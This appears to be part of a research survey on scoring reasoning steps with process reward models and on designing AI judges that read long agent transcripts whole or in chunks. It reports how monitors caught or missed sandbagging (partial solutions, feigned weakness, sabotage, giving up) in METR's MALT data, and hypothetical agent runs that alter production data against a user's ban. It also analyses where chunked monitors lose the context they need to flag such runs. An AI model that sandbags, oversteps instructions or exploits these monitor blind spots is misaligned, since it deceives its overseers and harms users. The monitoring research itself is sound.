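In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions, trained a process reward model on the labels, and scored each solution by the product of its step scores. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that using the lowest step score instead worked about as well.

Sun and colleagues compared seven rules for combining step scores: product, minimum, maximum, mean, last score, and two averages based on the odds that each step is correct. They tried the rules in best-of-N and in weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The product generally worked well in weighted voting and the minimum in best-of-N, but the results appear only as graphs, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

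One of their examples suggests why the product suits voting. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and the problem asks for the hallway's length. The wrong answer, 36 metres, got 139 votes, and the right answer, 10 metres, got 99. But the scores of the solutions that gave the wrong answer added up to 11.3, against 23.7 for the right one, so weighted voting chose the right answer. One of the wrong solutions had a score of 0.000067. The product gives a solution with several doubtful steps a score close to zero, so even a large number of such solutions adds little to an answer's total. The minimum would give these solutions more weight, because the minimum of scores between 0 and 1 is never lower than their product.

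The last step's score did poorly when the reward model was trained on human labels, and much better when it was trained on labels that software derived from final answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difference to what the step scores mean.

### Two meanings of a step score

A human labeller decides whether each step is correct. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that a given step is correct.

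In the automatic method, Monte Carlo estimation, software cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times, often eight. The label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer or, in a cruder version, 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, rather than whether the step is correct. That chance can be high after a wrong step if the model finishing the solution tends to fix the mistake, and it can be low after a correct step if the rest of the problem is hard.

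If the scores are probabilities of correctness, the product has a clear justification, which Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) build into the model in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Let $r_t$ be the probability that step $t$ is correct, given that the steps before it are. Then

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad P(\text{first error at step } j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t.$$

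This doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each $r_t$ already takes the earlier steps into account. The minimum is a rougher version of the same idea, since a solution can't be more likely to be correct than its least certain step.

If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the scores are successive forecasts of the same event. The forecast after step 3 already reflects steps 1 and 2, so multiplying all three counts the same doubts more than once. The minimum is the score from the point where the solution looked least promising, even if later steps resolved the doubt. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for models that produce such scores.

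The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two three-step solutions to the same problem get these scores:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If these scores are chances of eventual success, A's approach looked unpromising at first but is now 95% likely to be right. B is 70% likely to be right, so only the last score picks the better solution. If the scores are instead the probabilities that each step is correct, A's first step is probably wrong, and a high score on the last step doesn't make up for that. A then has a 17% chance of being free of errors and B a 34% chance, so the product and the minimum pick the better solution and the last score doesn't.

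### How much the rule mattered

Zhang and colleagues tested the three rules on eight solutions per problem, using a 7-billion-parameter solver and then a 72-billion-parameter one, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. The table gives their results for the reward models whose training labels they describe as human or Monte Carlo. The last two models learned from Monte Carlo labels that the researchers kept only where a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error.

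| Reward model | Labels | 7B solver: last | product | minimum | 72B solver: last | product | minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
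| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, judge agrees | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo, judge agrees | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The results fit the theory for human or judge-checked labels. The last score had the lowest accuracy in five of six comparisons and tied for the highest in the other. Zhang and colleagues write that the last score did significantly better for plain Monte Carlo labels across multiple reward models, but it leads in only one of eight comparisons in the table.

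Much of this mismatch comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics on which the last score sometimes did very badly. With the larger solver and RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, the last score was right on 67.1% of questions, compared with 83.4% for the product and 84.9% for taking the most common answer. Without MMLU STEM, the last score leads for three of the four Monte Carlo models with the smaller solver, though for one of them by less than 0.1 points. With the larger solver, it is clearly ahead for one model, clearly behind for another, and about level for the other two.

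Results on three Chinese benchmarks are even less consistent. With the smaller solver, using the last score was not the best rule for any of the four Monte Carlo models. With the larger solver, it was the best rule for the model trained on human labels, at 83.3% against 82.4% for the product and 82.3% for the minimum. The argument about what a score means is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that following it makes a reward model choose better answers.

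The choice of rule also mattered less than the choice of reward model. Changing the rule moved the averages in the table by at most 2.8 points, and often by less than one. With the smaller solver and the product rule, changing the reward model moved the average from 64.2% to 69.3%.

The differences are small partly because the rules often use the same step's score. For some reward models, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so the minimum and the last score were the same in those solutions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such models mostly grade the final answer. If so, taking the minimum of their step scores doesn't really test step-by-step judging.

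They also had general-purpose language models mark each step right or wrong, which is closer to how a judge grades an agent transcript. They then chose the solution with the largest share of steps marked right, which is the mean rule. With the smaller solver, the two judges reached 65.3% and 65.5%, slightly below the 66.2% for a majority vote with no judge. When the same judges compared whole solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, they reached 67.6% and 66.6%. With the larger solver, the tournament was better for one judge and worse for the other. The two procedures differ in both what the judge reads and whether it compares solutions, so the results don't show which difference changed the scores.

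### Later comparisons

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on Monte Carlo labels after reducing errors in the labels. They compared the minimum step score with the last step score on four mathematics benchmarks, using both best-of-8 and weighted voting.

| Reward model | Minimum | Minimum, with voting | Last score | Last score, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-Base | 69.1 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
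| SCAN-Pro | 70.1 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

The choice of rule for combining step scores made almost no difference for SCAN-Base. For SCAN-Pro, which had about twice as much training data, using the minimum score beat using the last score by 1.2 points, mostly because of a 3.5-point gap on Olympiad problems. One would expect the last score to do better for a model trained on Monte Carlo labels.

How Ding and colleagues cleaned the labels may be part of the reason. Near the first error, they divide the success rate after a step by the success rate on the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch and still solves it 40% of the time after a given step, that step gets a label of 1. Most other steps get 1 if any attempt succeeded. These labels measure whether a step did damage more than how likely success is, so taking the minimum makes sense.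 But SCAN-Base used the same kind of labels and showed no such gap, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Gadetsky and colleagues found that using the last step's score worked marginally better than multiplying all the step scores, although they define the scores as probabilities of correctness, which should favour the product. They trained their reward model without human labels or known answers, using the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step.

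Small differences between rules are hard to interpret. When Gadetsky and colleagues ran best-of-8 with ten reward models on three benchmarks, the averages all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. Results on a single benchmark varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points. Two rules that rank the same solutions share some of that randomness, so comparing them is less noisy than comparing separate runs. Still, a gap of a few tenths of a point in one run is little reason to prefer one rule over another.

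### The assumption that one error spoils everything

The product and the minimum of the step scores measure a whole solution well only if one wrong step makes the solution wrong. Jia and colleagues, whose weakest-link rule appeared in the previous section, use this assumption to train a reward model from final answers alone. They treat a solution as a bag of prefixes and label only the whole bag as good or bad, so the model has to learn which prefixes contain an error.

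Every extension of a faulty prefix is also faulty, so the longest prefix is enough to determine the label of the bag. Jia and colleagues trained a model with the maximum rule, which sets a solution's error probability to that of its worst prefix. The rule was supposed to make the model find the faulty step, but the model learned to grade outcomes instead, giving error probabilities near zero at every early position and a high one only at the end.

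The replacement was the weighted average described earlier. Its best temperature was 1.0 in the main experiments, 0.2 on a dataset with human labels and 0.03 on questions from 14 subjects, though the base model also differed between some of these tests. At a temperature of 1.0, a prefix that is certainly wrong gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that is certainly right, so a rule meant to follow the weakest link is close to a plain mean.

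Averaging works better on scores for prefixes than on scores for separate chunks. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 3, eight of its ten prefixes contain the error, so a perfect reward model would give a mean error probability of 0.8. If a judge instead reads ten chunks separately and only the third contains an error, perfect verdicts give a mean of 0.1. A rule that works on prefix scores can therefore fail on chunk verdicts, even for the same mistake.

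The assumption can fail even in mathematics, because a solver sometimes reaches the right answer through a wrong step. To test how much this matters in training, Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in their training set with flawed ones still labelled correct. The model's score for locating errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, so a moderate number of mislabelled solutions did little harm.

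Mistakes that are later corrected are a bigger problem for agents. For solutions with backtracking, Jia and colleagues suggest representing the reasoning as a graph of claims, with arrows from each claim to the ones it supports. When the solver retracts a claim, the judge deletes it and scores what is left. A drop in error probability from one step to the next would then show that the solver had fixed something. They don't test this idea.

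For an agent, the idea works only if the mistake can be undone. In the billing example, the repair at step 24 replaces the edit that broke the test, so a judge can reasonably ignore the faulty edit. The script at step 47 changed customers' records against the user's instructions, and a later message retracting it would not undo the violation. Only the second error spoils the run, so a judge that applies one rule to every kind of error will misjudge some runs.

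### From ranking solutions to grading agent runs

Best-of-N requires only that a good solution score higher than the bad solutions to the same problem. Passing or failing a run requires a threshold that works across different tasks, which is much harder. Suppose a good and a bad solution score 0.9 and 0.6 on a short problem, and 0.5 and 0.2 on a long one. Best-of-N picks the right solution both times, but no threshold separates the good solutions from the bad ones, because any threshold low enough to pass the good long solution also passes the bad short one. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge will produce false passes and false alarms.

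It also gives full credit for a right answer with a flawed derivation. A reward model can do well at choosing answers and badly at finding mistakes. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, SCAN-Pro and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B both averaged 70.1% in best-of-8, but they scored 59.1 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd located the error only 3.8% of the time. The last score had a clear lead for this same model in their main table. A method that predicts the final answer well could be useless for judging an agent that issues the right refund without the required check.

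The solutions in these experiments are also short. Jia and colleagues note that their bags usually hold no more than a few dozen prefixes, while an agent run can have hundreds of steps. The product tends to fall as the number of steps grows, so this effect matters more for agents. The geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product, removes the effect, so two hundred scores of 0.98 give 0.98. But changing one of them to 0.1 lowers the result only to 0.97, so the geometric mean obscures a single serious error almost as much as the ordinary mean does.

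A process reward model usually scores a step after reading the problem and every earlier step, so its last score can reflect the whole solution. If a judge reads each chunk of an agent transcript alone, its last score reflects only the final chunk, and the mathematics results for the last score don't apply.

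## Experiments comparing whole-transcript and chunked reading

In the mathematics experiments, the reward models read every solution the same way, and only the rule for combining their scores changed. With agent transcripts, a designer first has to decide whether to split the text into chunks. Few experiments have compared whole-transcript and chunked reading on the same runs, and their results conflict, partly because the judges answered different questions.

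### Sandbagging in METR's transcripts

The most direct comparison uses MALT, a dataset of long agent transcripts from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It covers 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. 293 were benign, and 260 came from MALT's sandbagging group, in which the agent mostly did worse than it could on purpose. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each transcript for sandbagging from 0 to 100, once after reading it whole and once after reading it in chunks of 20 messages (roughly ten steps). In the chunked version, the highest chunk score became the transcript's score. The threshold was 50 for both methods.

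| Type of sandbagging | Share of the whole-transcript judge's misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | About 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refusing | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | Slight gain |
| Reasoning about matters the task doesn't require | None (both methods missed all 53 cases) |
| Giving up early | None (both methods missed all 17 cases) |

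Chunking did worse than whole-transcript reading on only one transcript. But the percentages are shares of the other judge's misses, not of all bad transcripts, so they don't measure how often chunking worked overall. Both methods missed two types of bad transcript, scoring them near zero. These types make up 27% of the bad transcripts.

All of the chunked judge's errors were misses, so it raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts. This is surprising because, even with five chunks per transcript, a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each chunk would have failed about 28 benign transcripts. The judge tended to give scores close to 0 or 100, so clean chunks probably scored far below the threshold for flagging.

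The experimenters suggest that chunking helped where the evidence was concentrated in a short stretch of the transcript. A judge that reads only that stretch has little else to weigh it against, while a judge that reads the whole transcript may let thousands of ordinary messages outweigh it. The whole-transcript judge could probably find the relevant text, since GPT-4.1 mini can find a planted fact anywhere in a million tokens in OpenAI's own tests, but deciding whether a stretch of behaviour amounts to sandbagging is harder than retrieving a fact.

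Transcript length alone doesn't explain the results. At around 55,000 tokens, the whole-transcript judge caught about half of the refusals but almost none of the partial solutions. Both methods also did better on longer refusal transcripts than on shorter ones. The locality hypothesis fits these differences, but the experimenters based it on examples and didn't measure how concentrated the evidence was.

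The experiment was part of a 30-hour project and tested only one chunk size, one combination rule and one pass mark. The judge was an old, small model. A stronger model might miss less when it reads the whole transcript, although stronger models also miss more as transcripts grow. Most of the agents sandbagged because a prompt told them to. The main exception was the 17 cases of giving up, which neither method caught.

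The setup may also have favoured chunking. The experimenters deleted the first message of each sandbagging transcript because it contained the instruction to sandbag, which would have revealed the answer. This removed an early message that changes the meaning of later ones, which a whole-transcript judge can use and a chunk judge can't. For the partial solutions, where chunking gained most, the deleted prompt had told the agent to leave some of the work undone so that the user could learn. A judge that saw this prompt could reasonably have passed those runs.

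### The OSWorld-Pro team's search for a judge

Wang and colleagues first had the judge read a run in very small pieces, but ended up having it read the whole run in one call. In OSWorld-Pro, their benchmark of computer-use tasks, the judge identifies each step's subgoal and assesses whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it.

Their first design made a separate call for every pair of step and subgoal. The judge received one screenshot with the agent's reasoning and action, and answered yes or no to whether the step targeted the subgoal. If it did, the judge assessed feasibility, progress and completion in further calls. An average run has 55 steps and an average task has 9 subgoals, which makes about 500 calls before any follow-up questions. The calls could run in parallel, but the design ignored the order of the subgoals. In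 these tasks, an agent either stays on the subgoal from the previous step or moves to the next one, and a judge that receives only one step can't use that fact.

The second design cut the number of calls to one per step and told the judge which subgoals it had assigned to all the earlier steps. Each call had to wait for the one before it, so judging took much longer. A mistake on one step could also lead to mistakes on later steps, since the judge was relying on its own earlier answers.

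Wang and colleagues then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from previous calls, so they put every step into a single request. The final judge reads all the screenshots, reasoning and actions in order and returns an entry for each step. Using GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the judge got the final status right for 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for independent human reviewers.

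They give reasons for dropping the split designs but no accuracy figures for them. The search therefore shows that one call was more practical for this task, but not that it was more accurate. A team whose judge can't accept hundreds of screenshots at once would still have to split the run, and the search doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

The OSWorld-Pro judge read whole runs averaging about 145,000 tokens per task, near the upper limit in the MALT experiment, so length can't be the main reason the two projects favoured different designs. The form of the judge's answer may matter more. The MALT judge gave one score for a whole transcript and could easily miss a bad stretch. The OSWorld-Pro judge had to comment on every step, which forced it to go through the run in order even though it made only one call.

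### Separating the cut from the instruction

Some of the benefit of splitting may therefore come from making the judge consider every step. Mohammadi tested this on simulated customer-support runs of about six steps, using 100 clean runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each. Every judge that saw the steps read the whole run in one call.

In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was the same as in the clean version. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check each step flagged all 200 and none of the clean runs. When the same model was given every step but told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. A judge given only the request and the reply flagged 33% of the clean runs and couldn't distinguish them from these faulty ones.

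The instruction to check each step doesn't work for every model. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instruction flagged all 100 clean runs. The larger model flagged none of them, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, almost half of its flags would be wrong if only 5% of runs were faulty.

On longer runs, asking for step-by-step findings in one call may not be enough. Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the TRAIL transcripts in two ways. In one, it read the whole transcript and listed the faulty spans (single model or tool calls). In the other, it judged spans separately within a larger system that also scored the run as a whole. On the research-style runs, human annotators had also marked 82% of the spans that the larger system flagged, against 29% of those that the single call flagged. On the longer software-engineering runs,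 the figures were 86% and 7%.

These figures measure how often a flag is on the right span, and they ignore errors that the judge never flagged. The single-call judge also has to name the right span out of a very long transcript, whereas a judge that reads one span already knows which one it is. The gap was much smaller when judges were scored on identifying which kinds of error occurred in a run. The F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and wrong flags, were 0.55 against 0.43 on the research runs and 0.70 against 0.50 on the software runs. The labels are also noisy, because annotators marked the same malformed tool call sometimes on the model's span and sometimes on the tool's. So the comparison gives good evidence that splitting helps a judge locate errors, and weaker evidence that it helps the judge decide whether a run was bad.

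*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching misbehaving agents early, varied how much of the history a step judge could see in runs of at most 20 steps. The judge's score for timely detection was 0.52 with the current step alone, 0.56 with a three-step window, 0.59 with a five-step window and 0.55 with the entire history. Some context helped, and going from five steps to the entire history seemed to hurt a little, but the differences are small and the runs are far shorter than those that have to be split.

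### What happens to false alarms

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Microsoft researchers Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of error on runs with human verdicts. Their system, the Universal Verifier, divides the evidence by requirement instead of by time. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and gives a verdict on the whole run. Judging a run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

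They compared it with two older judges. WebVoyager's judge is given all the screenshots in one call (or the last 30 if there are too many), and WebJudge selects a few screenshots for the run as a whole. The table shows results for all three judges using GPT-5.2, on 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's annotators and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

| Judge | False passes, 140 runs | False alarms, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False alarms, 106 runs |
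|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |
| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |

On the first set, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds. On the second, it accepted far fewer bad runs than WebVoyager's judge but rejected many more good ones. Its Youden's J on that set was 0.61, against 0.54 for WebVoyager's judge, so much of the apparent gain came from being stricter. Rosset and colleagues changed several things at once, including the criteria, the access to the agent's actions and the number of passes. They estimate that better criteria alone accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with humans. The results support the system as a whole, but they don't show how much splitting contributed.

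Reading more text at once can also raise the rejection rate. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that judges rejected more when they read longer spans of planned actions, but were no better at telling good from bad. A team that measures only how many bad runs its judge catches could mistake the extra rejections for an improvement.

A result from one judge model may not hold for another. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six judging methods across five models on runs by phone-operating agents, and no method was best in every case. Whole-transcript and chunked reading probably need to be compared again whenever the judge model changes.

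### What a cut loses

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses from chunked reading into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chunked}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{combining}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}.$$

The first term is the information that the pieces can't convey even if the model answers perfectly on each one. The second comes from combining the answers badly, and the third from the model's mistakes on individual pieces. Each term is the negative logarithm of the share of the ideal score kept at that stage, so the terms can be added together.

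They show that if a single reader's loss grows faster than in proportion to length, and the loss per chunk stays bounded, chunked reading must have the lower loss beyond some length. That loss may still be large, because small losses on many chunks can add up. Their experiments used models from 2024 on tasks such as finding numbers and answering questions about long texts, not on judging agents.

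Judging the pieces better can't reduce the first term. This loss has at least six sources in agent transcripts. Small changes to the 60-step billing example, which is cut after steps 20 and 40, can illustrate them.

| What the cut separates | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A standing instruction and the act it governs | The user forbids changes to the production database at step 4, and a script changes it at step 47 | False pass |
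| A claim and its origin | At step 60, the agent reports that the new totals match the ledger, which it either checked at step 30 or never checked | Either |
| The start and end of a slow drift | The agent tidies a nearby function at step 15, rewrites the invoice module at step 35 and changes the company's pricing rules at step 55 | False pass |
| The rounds of a loop | The agent runs the same failing command at steps 18, 38 and 58 | False pass |
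| The parts of a harm that exists only in sum | The agent may refund up to £1,000 in total, and it refunds £400 at each of steps 12, 32 and 52 | False pass |
| A mistake and its later repair | The agent breaks a test at step 39 and repairs it at step 42 | False alarm |

The simplest way to keep a judge from losing the user's instructions is to repeat them with every chunk. Lù and colleagues found that without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B could not separate recordings that matched their instruction from those that didn't, and accepted 98.9% of each. But copying only the opening prompt would still lose the prohibition in the billing example, because the user gave it at step 4.

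Losing a permission can instead cause a false alarm. If the user had allowed the database change at step 4, a cautious judge of the third chunk might flag it anyway. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a way to compress long transcripts for safety judging, reports that its false alarms came mostly from reading security terms such as "webshell" as violations. To avoid this, a judge has to know what the user authorised. In most of the unsafe runs that the method missed, the danger lay in links between steps, for instance when text in a tool's output takes control of what the agent does next.

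One agent in the study by Rosset and colleagues reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but a page it had opened earlier gave 2.8%. A judge can catch this error only by comparing the report with the earlier page. To establish that a claim has no source at all, the judge has to check everything that came before it.

A judge that can see the whole run may still not make this check. Mohammadi planted four different invented promises in the final replies. The judge told to check each step flagged one of them every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases.

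In the run where Madvil and colleagues' whole-run judges noticed the lack of relevant results, those judges also noticed that the agent kept failing to adapt after repeated errors. The judges of single calls missed this. Software could find many loops by counting identical commands, without a judge. Drift from the original request is harder to detect because no step repeats. Comparing each chunk with the original request should work better than comparing it with the previous chunk, because consecutive chunks may differ very little.

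**Harm in sum.** Repeating the refund limit in every chunk wouldn't help, because each £400 refund is within it. But the judge could report the amount refunded in each chunk, and software could add the amounts to get £1,200. This works only if the designer knows beforehand what to add up. Xu and colleagues use the same idea to find the second-smallest number in a long list, by asking for the two smallest numbers in each chunk.

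A judge that sees only the past can misjudge steps whose value appears later. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge ranked the steps of a run by how much each contributed. Showing it the full run, instead of only the steps so far, changed a step's rank by 3.3 places on average. In one household task, the judge at first gave a low score to opening a microwave. The score rose to 0.66 when the judge could see the agent heat a mug in it, and to 0.76 with the full run. The change improved the judgment in this case, though other changes in rank may not.

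### Which errors favour which reading

Chunks are the better choice when a short stretch contains both the error and the reason it is an error, such as a malformed tool call, a password sent to an outside address, or a passage where the agent plans to underperform. The advantage should be largest in long transcripts when the judge is looking for the single worst moment and rarely flags clean chunks.

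Reading the whole run is better for missing checks, unsupported claims, totals, slow changes and repaired mistakes. It also suits tasks like OSWorld-Pro, where the order of the steps helps the judge interpret each one. If the run fits in one call, telling the judge to account for every step may bring some of the benefit of splitting while keeping the connections between steps. Mohammadi's results support this for six-step runs, but Madvil and colleagues' results make it doubtful for very long ones.

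Harmful side effects are difficult to catch with either whole-transcript or chunked reading. The act may take up a single step, far from the instruction that makes it harmful. Lù and colleagues found that whole-run judges were worse at identifying bad side effects than at identifying any other type of failure, even with the instruction in view. Rosset and colleagues check for side effects in a separate pass over the run, because criteria written beforehand can't anticipate them all. A team that judges in chunks could add the same kind of pass.

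## Designs for boundaries, overlap and running memory

How much information is lost when a transcript is split depends on where the cuts fall, whether neighbouring chunks overlap, and what each chunk's judge knows about earlier chunks. STITCH, the most fully described method for judging agent runs in chunks, combines carefully placed cuts with a running memory.

### How STITCH reads a run

The CodeArts Model Team built STITCH to pick training data from long coding runs, and describe it in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. It treats a run as a sequence of messages $s_1, \dots, s_N$, in which an action and the observation that follows it are separate items. A safety function $\sigma(s_t)$ marks where a cut may fall. It equals 1 after an observation or when a new user message arrives, and 0 while a tool call is still waiting for its result. If $t_{k-1}$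 is the position of the last cut, the next one falls at

$$t_k=\min\big(P_k\cup\{t_{k-1}+L_{\max}\}\big), \qquad P_k=\{t : t-t_{k-1}\ge L_{\min},\ \sigma(s_t)=1\}.$$

A chunk ends at the first safe point that makes it at least $L_{\min}$ messages long. If it reaches $L_{\max}$ messages without one, it ends there, even if that splits a command from its output. Most agents alternate between actions and observations, so a safe point usually comes within a message or two of the minimum, and chunks rarely reach the maximum. The formula counts messages rather than tokens, so a chunk full of long web pages could still overflow the judge's context window.

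Read literally, the formula also puts a new user message at the end of the old chunk, so the next judge sees the work without the request that prompted it. Cutting just before the message would easily avoid this.

The judge then reads the chunks in order:

$$(S_k, m_k)=f_{\text{map}}(B_k, m_{k-1}), \qquad m_0=\emptyset.$$

The judge receives each chunk $B_k$ with the memory $m_{k-1}$, a short summary written at the end of the previous chunk. It divides the chunk into segments that each cover one sub-task, and lists them in $S_k$ with each segment's description, first and last steps, and quality score from 1 to 10. It also writes the new memory $m_k$. A final reduction step receives the segment lists from all the chunks, but not the transcript or the memories, and assesses whether the agent had a coherent strategy, whether it completed the task and whether it got stuck in loops.

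### The billing run under STITCH

Suppose $L_{\min}$ is 40 messages. Each of the 60 steps in the billing example has two messages, an action and an observation, so the 40th message is the observation from step 20. That is a safe point, and the cuts fall after steps 20 and 40, as before.

In chunk 2, the judge can put the broken test at step 21 and its repair at step 24 into one segment. In the CodeArts team's example of a medium-scoring segment, the agent notices a problem in earlier results and fixes it, so a corrected mistake would lower the score without failing the run.

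At step 4, the user bans changes to the production database. The judge of chunk 3 sees this ban only if the judge writes it into $m_1$ and then copies it into $m_2$, even though nothing in steps 21 to 40 concerns the database. If either memory omits the ban, the script at step 47 looks as harmless as it would without a memory.

The final reduction could still catch the violation, but only if one segment description mentions the ban and another mentions that the script altered production data. A judge that wasn't shown the ban has little reason to record the alteration. Even if it was shown the ban, it might score the segment well, because STITCH's scale measures local reasoning and efficiency, not whether the agent obeyed the user.

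A memory can also keep an instruction but distort it. If $m_1$ shortens the ban to "don't change the database", the judge may wrongly flag a script that changes only a test copy.

The risk that a running memory loses an instruction grows with the number of chunks. One method tested in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, updates its memory after every 5,000 tokens. At that size, a 150,000-token transcript has 30 chunks, and an instruction in the first must survive 29 updates to reach the last. If each update has a 99% chance of keeping the instruction, it reaches the last chunk 75% of the time. With a 95% chance, that falls to 23%. These figures assume that losses are independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because a sentence that seemed worth keeping once will often seem worth keeping again.

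Repeating the user's messages with every chunk lets each judge see the instructions, but not facts that appear only in earlier tool output. For example, a settings file that the agent opened at step 9 may be the only evidence that an address belongs to the production database. The judge of chunk 3 then needs either a memory that includes this fact or a way to look it up.

### What STITCH's results test

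The CodeArts team fine-tuned four models on data selected by STITCH and compared them with models trained by ordinary rejection sampling, which keeps only successful runs. The table shows the percentage of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified that each model solved, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | Ordinary filtering | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
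| Qwen3-Coder | 30B | 26.6 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230B | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355B | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |

The smallest model gained 9 points over ordinary filtering. The two largest gained only about 2 points over their untrained versions, and the CodeArts team suggests they may already have been near their limit on this benchmark. On 128 Java issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.8% after STITCH and 38.3% after ordinary filtering, a difference of seven issues.

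These results support STITCH as a way of selecting training data, but they provide little evidence about whether its cuts or its memory help. Before the judge reads anything, a statistical model discards unpromising runs using features such as the number of lines changed and the share of tool calls that succeed. STITCH also keeps good segments from runs that are poor overall, and trains only on tokens that it rates as valuable. Any of these could account for the gains. The CodeArts team didn't test the same judge without its memory or with fixed-length cuts, and didn't compare the judge's scores with human verdicts.

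### Chunks that follow the reasoning

STITCH's safe points keep a command with its output, but a cut can still fall in the middle of a sub-task. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead divides written solutions to mathematics problems by content. The usual method splits them at blank lines, which often separates a sentence such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces, leaving a judge little to assess in either piece.

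Under their rules, a good chunk serves a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing one calculation, and its lines follow continuous reasoning. A new chunk begins when the solution enters a new phase, such as when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

The model that generates the solutions learns to mark these boundaries as it writes. Xiong and colleagues had it answer 20,000 problems 16 times each and kept up to four correct solutions per problem. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then made eight attempts at dividing each solution according to the rules. Xiong and colleagues kept only the attempts that reproduced the original text exactly and had the right format, and fine-tuned the first model on them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average number of pieces per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0, and accuracy on a standard test barely changed,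 from 44.2% to 44.7%.

The experiment tested whether better chunks make better judges by training 1.5-billion-parameter judges on both kinds of chunks and scoring them on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first error. The labels came from Monte Carlo estimation and recorded either whether any attempt succeeded or how much the chunk changed the success rate.

| Labels | Training of the judge | Split at blank lines | Split by content |
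|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | Supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Any success | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Change in success rate | Supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Change in success rate | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

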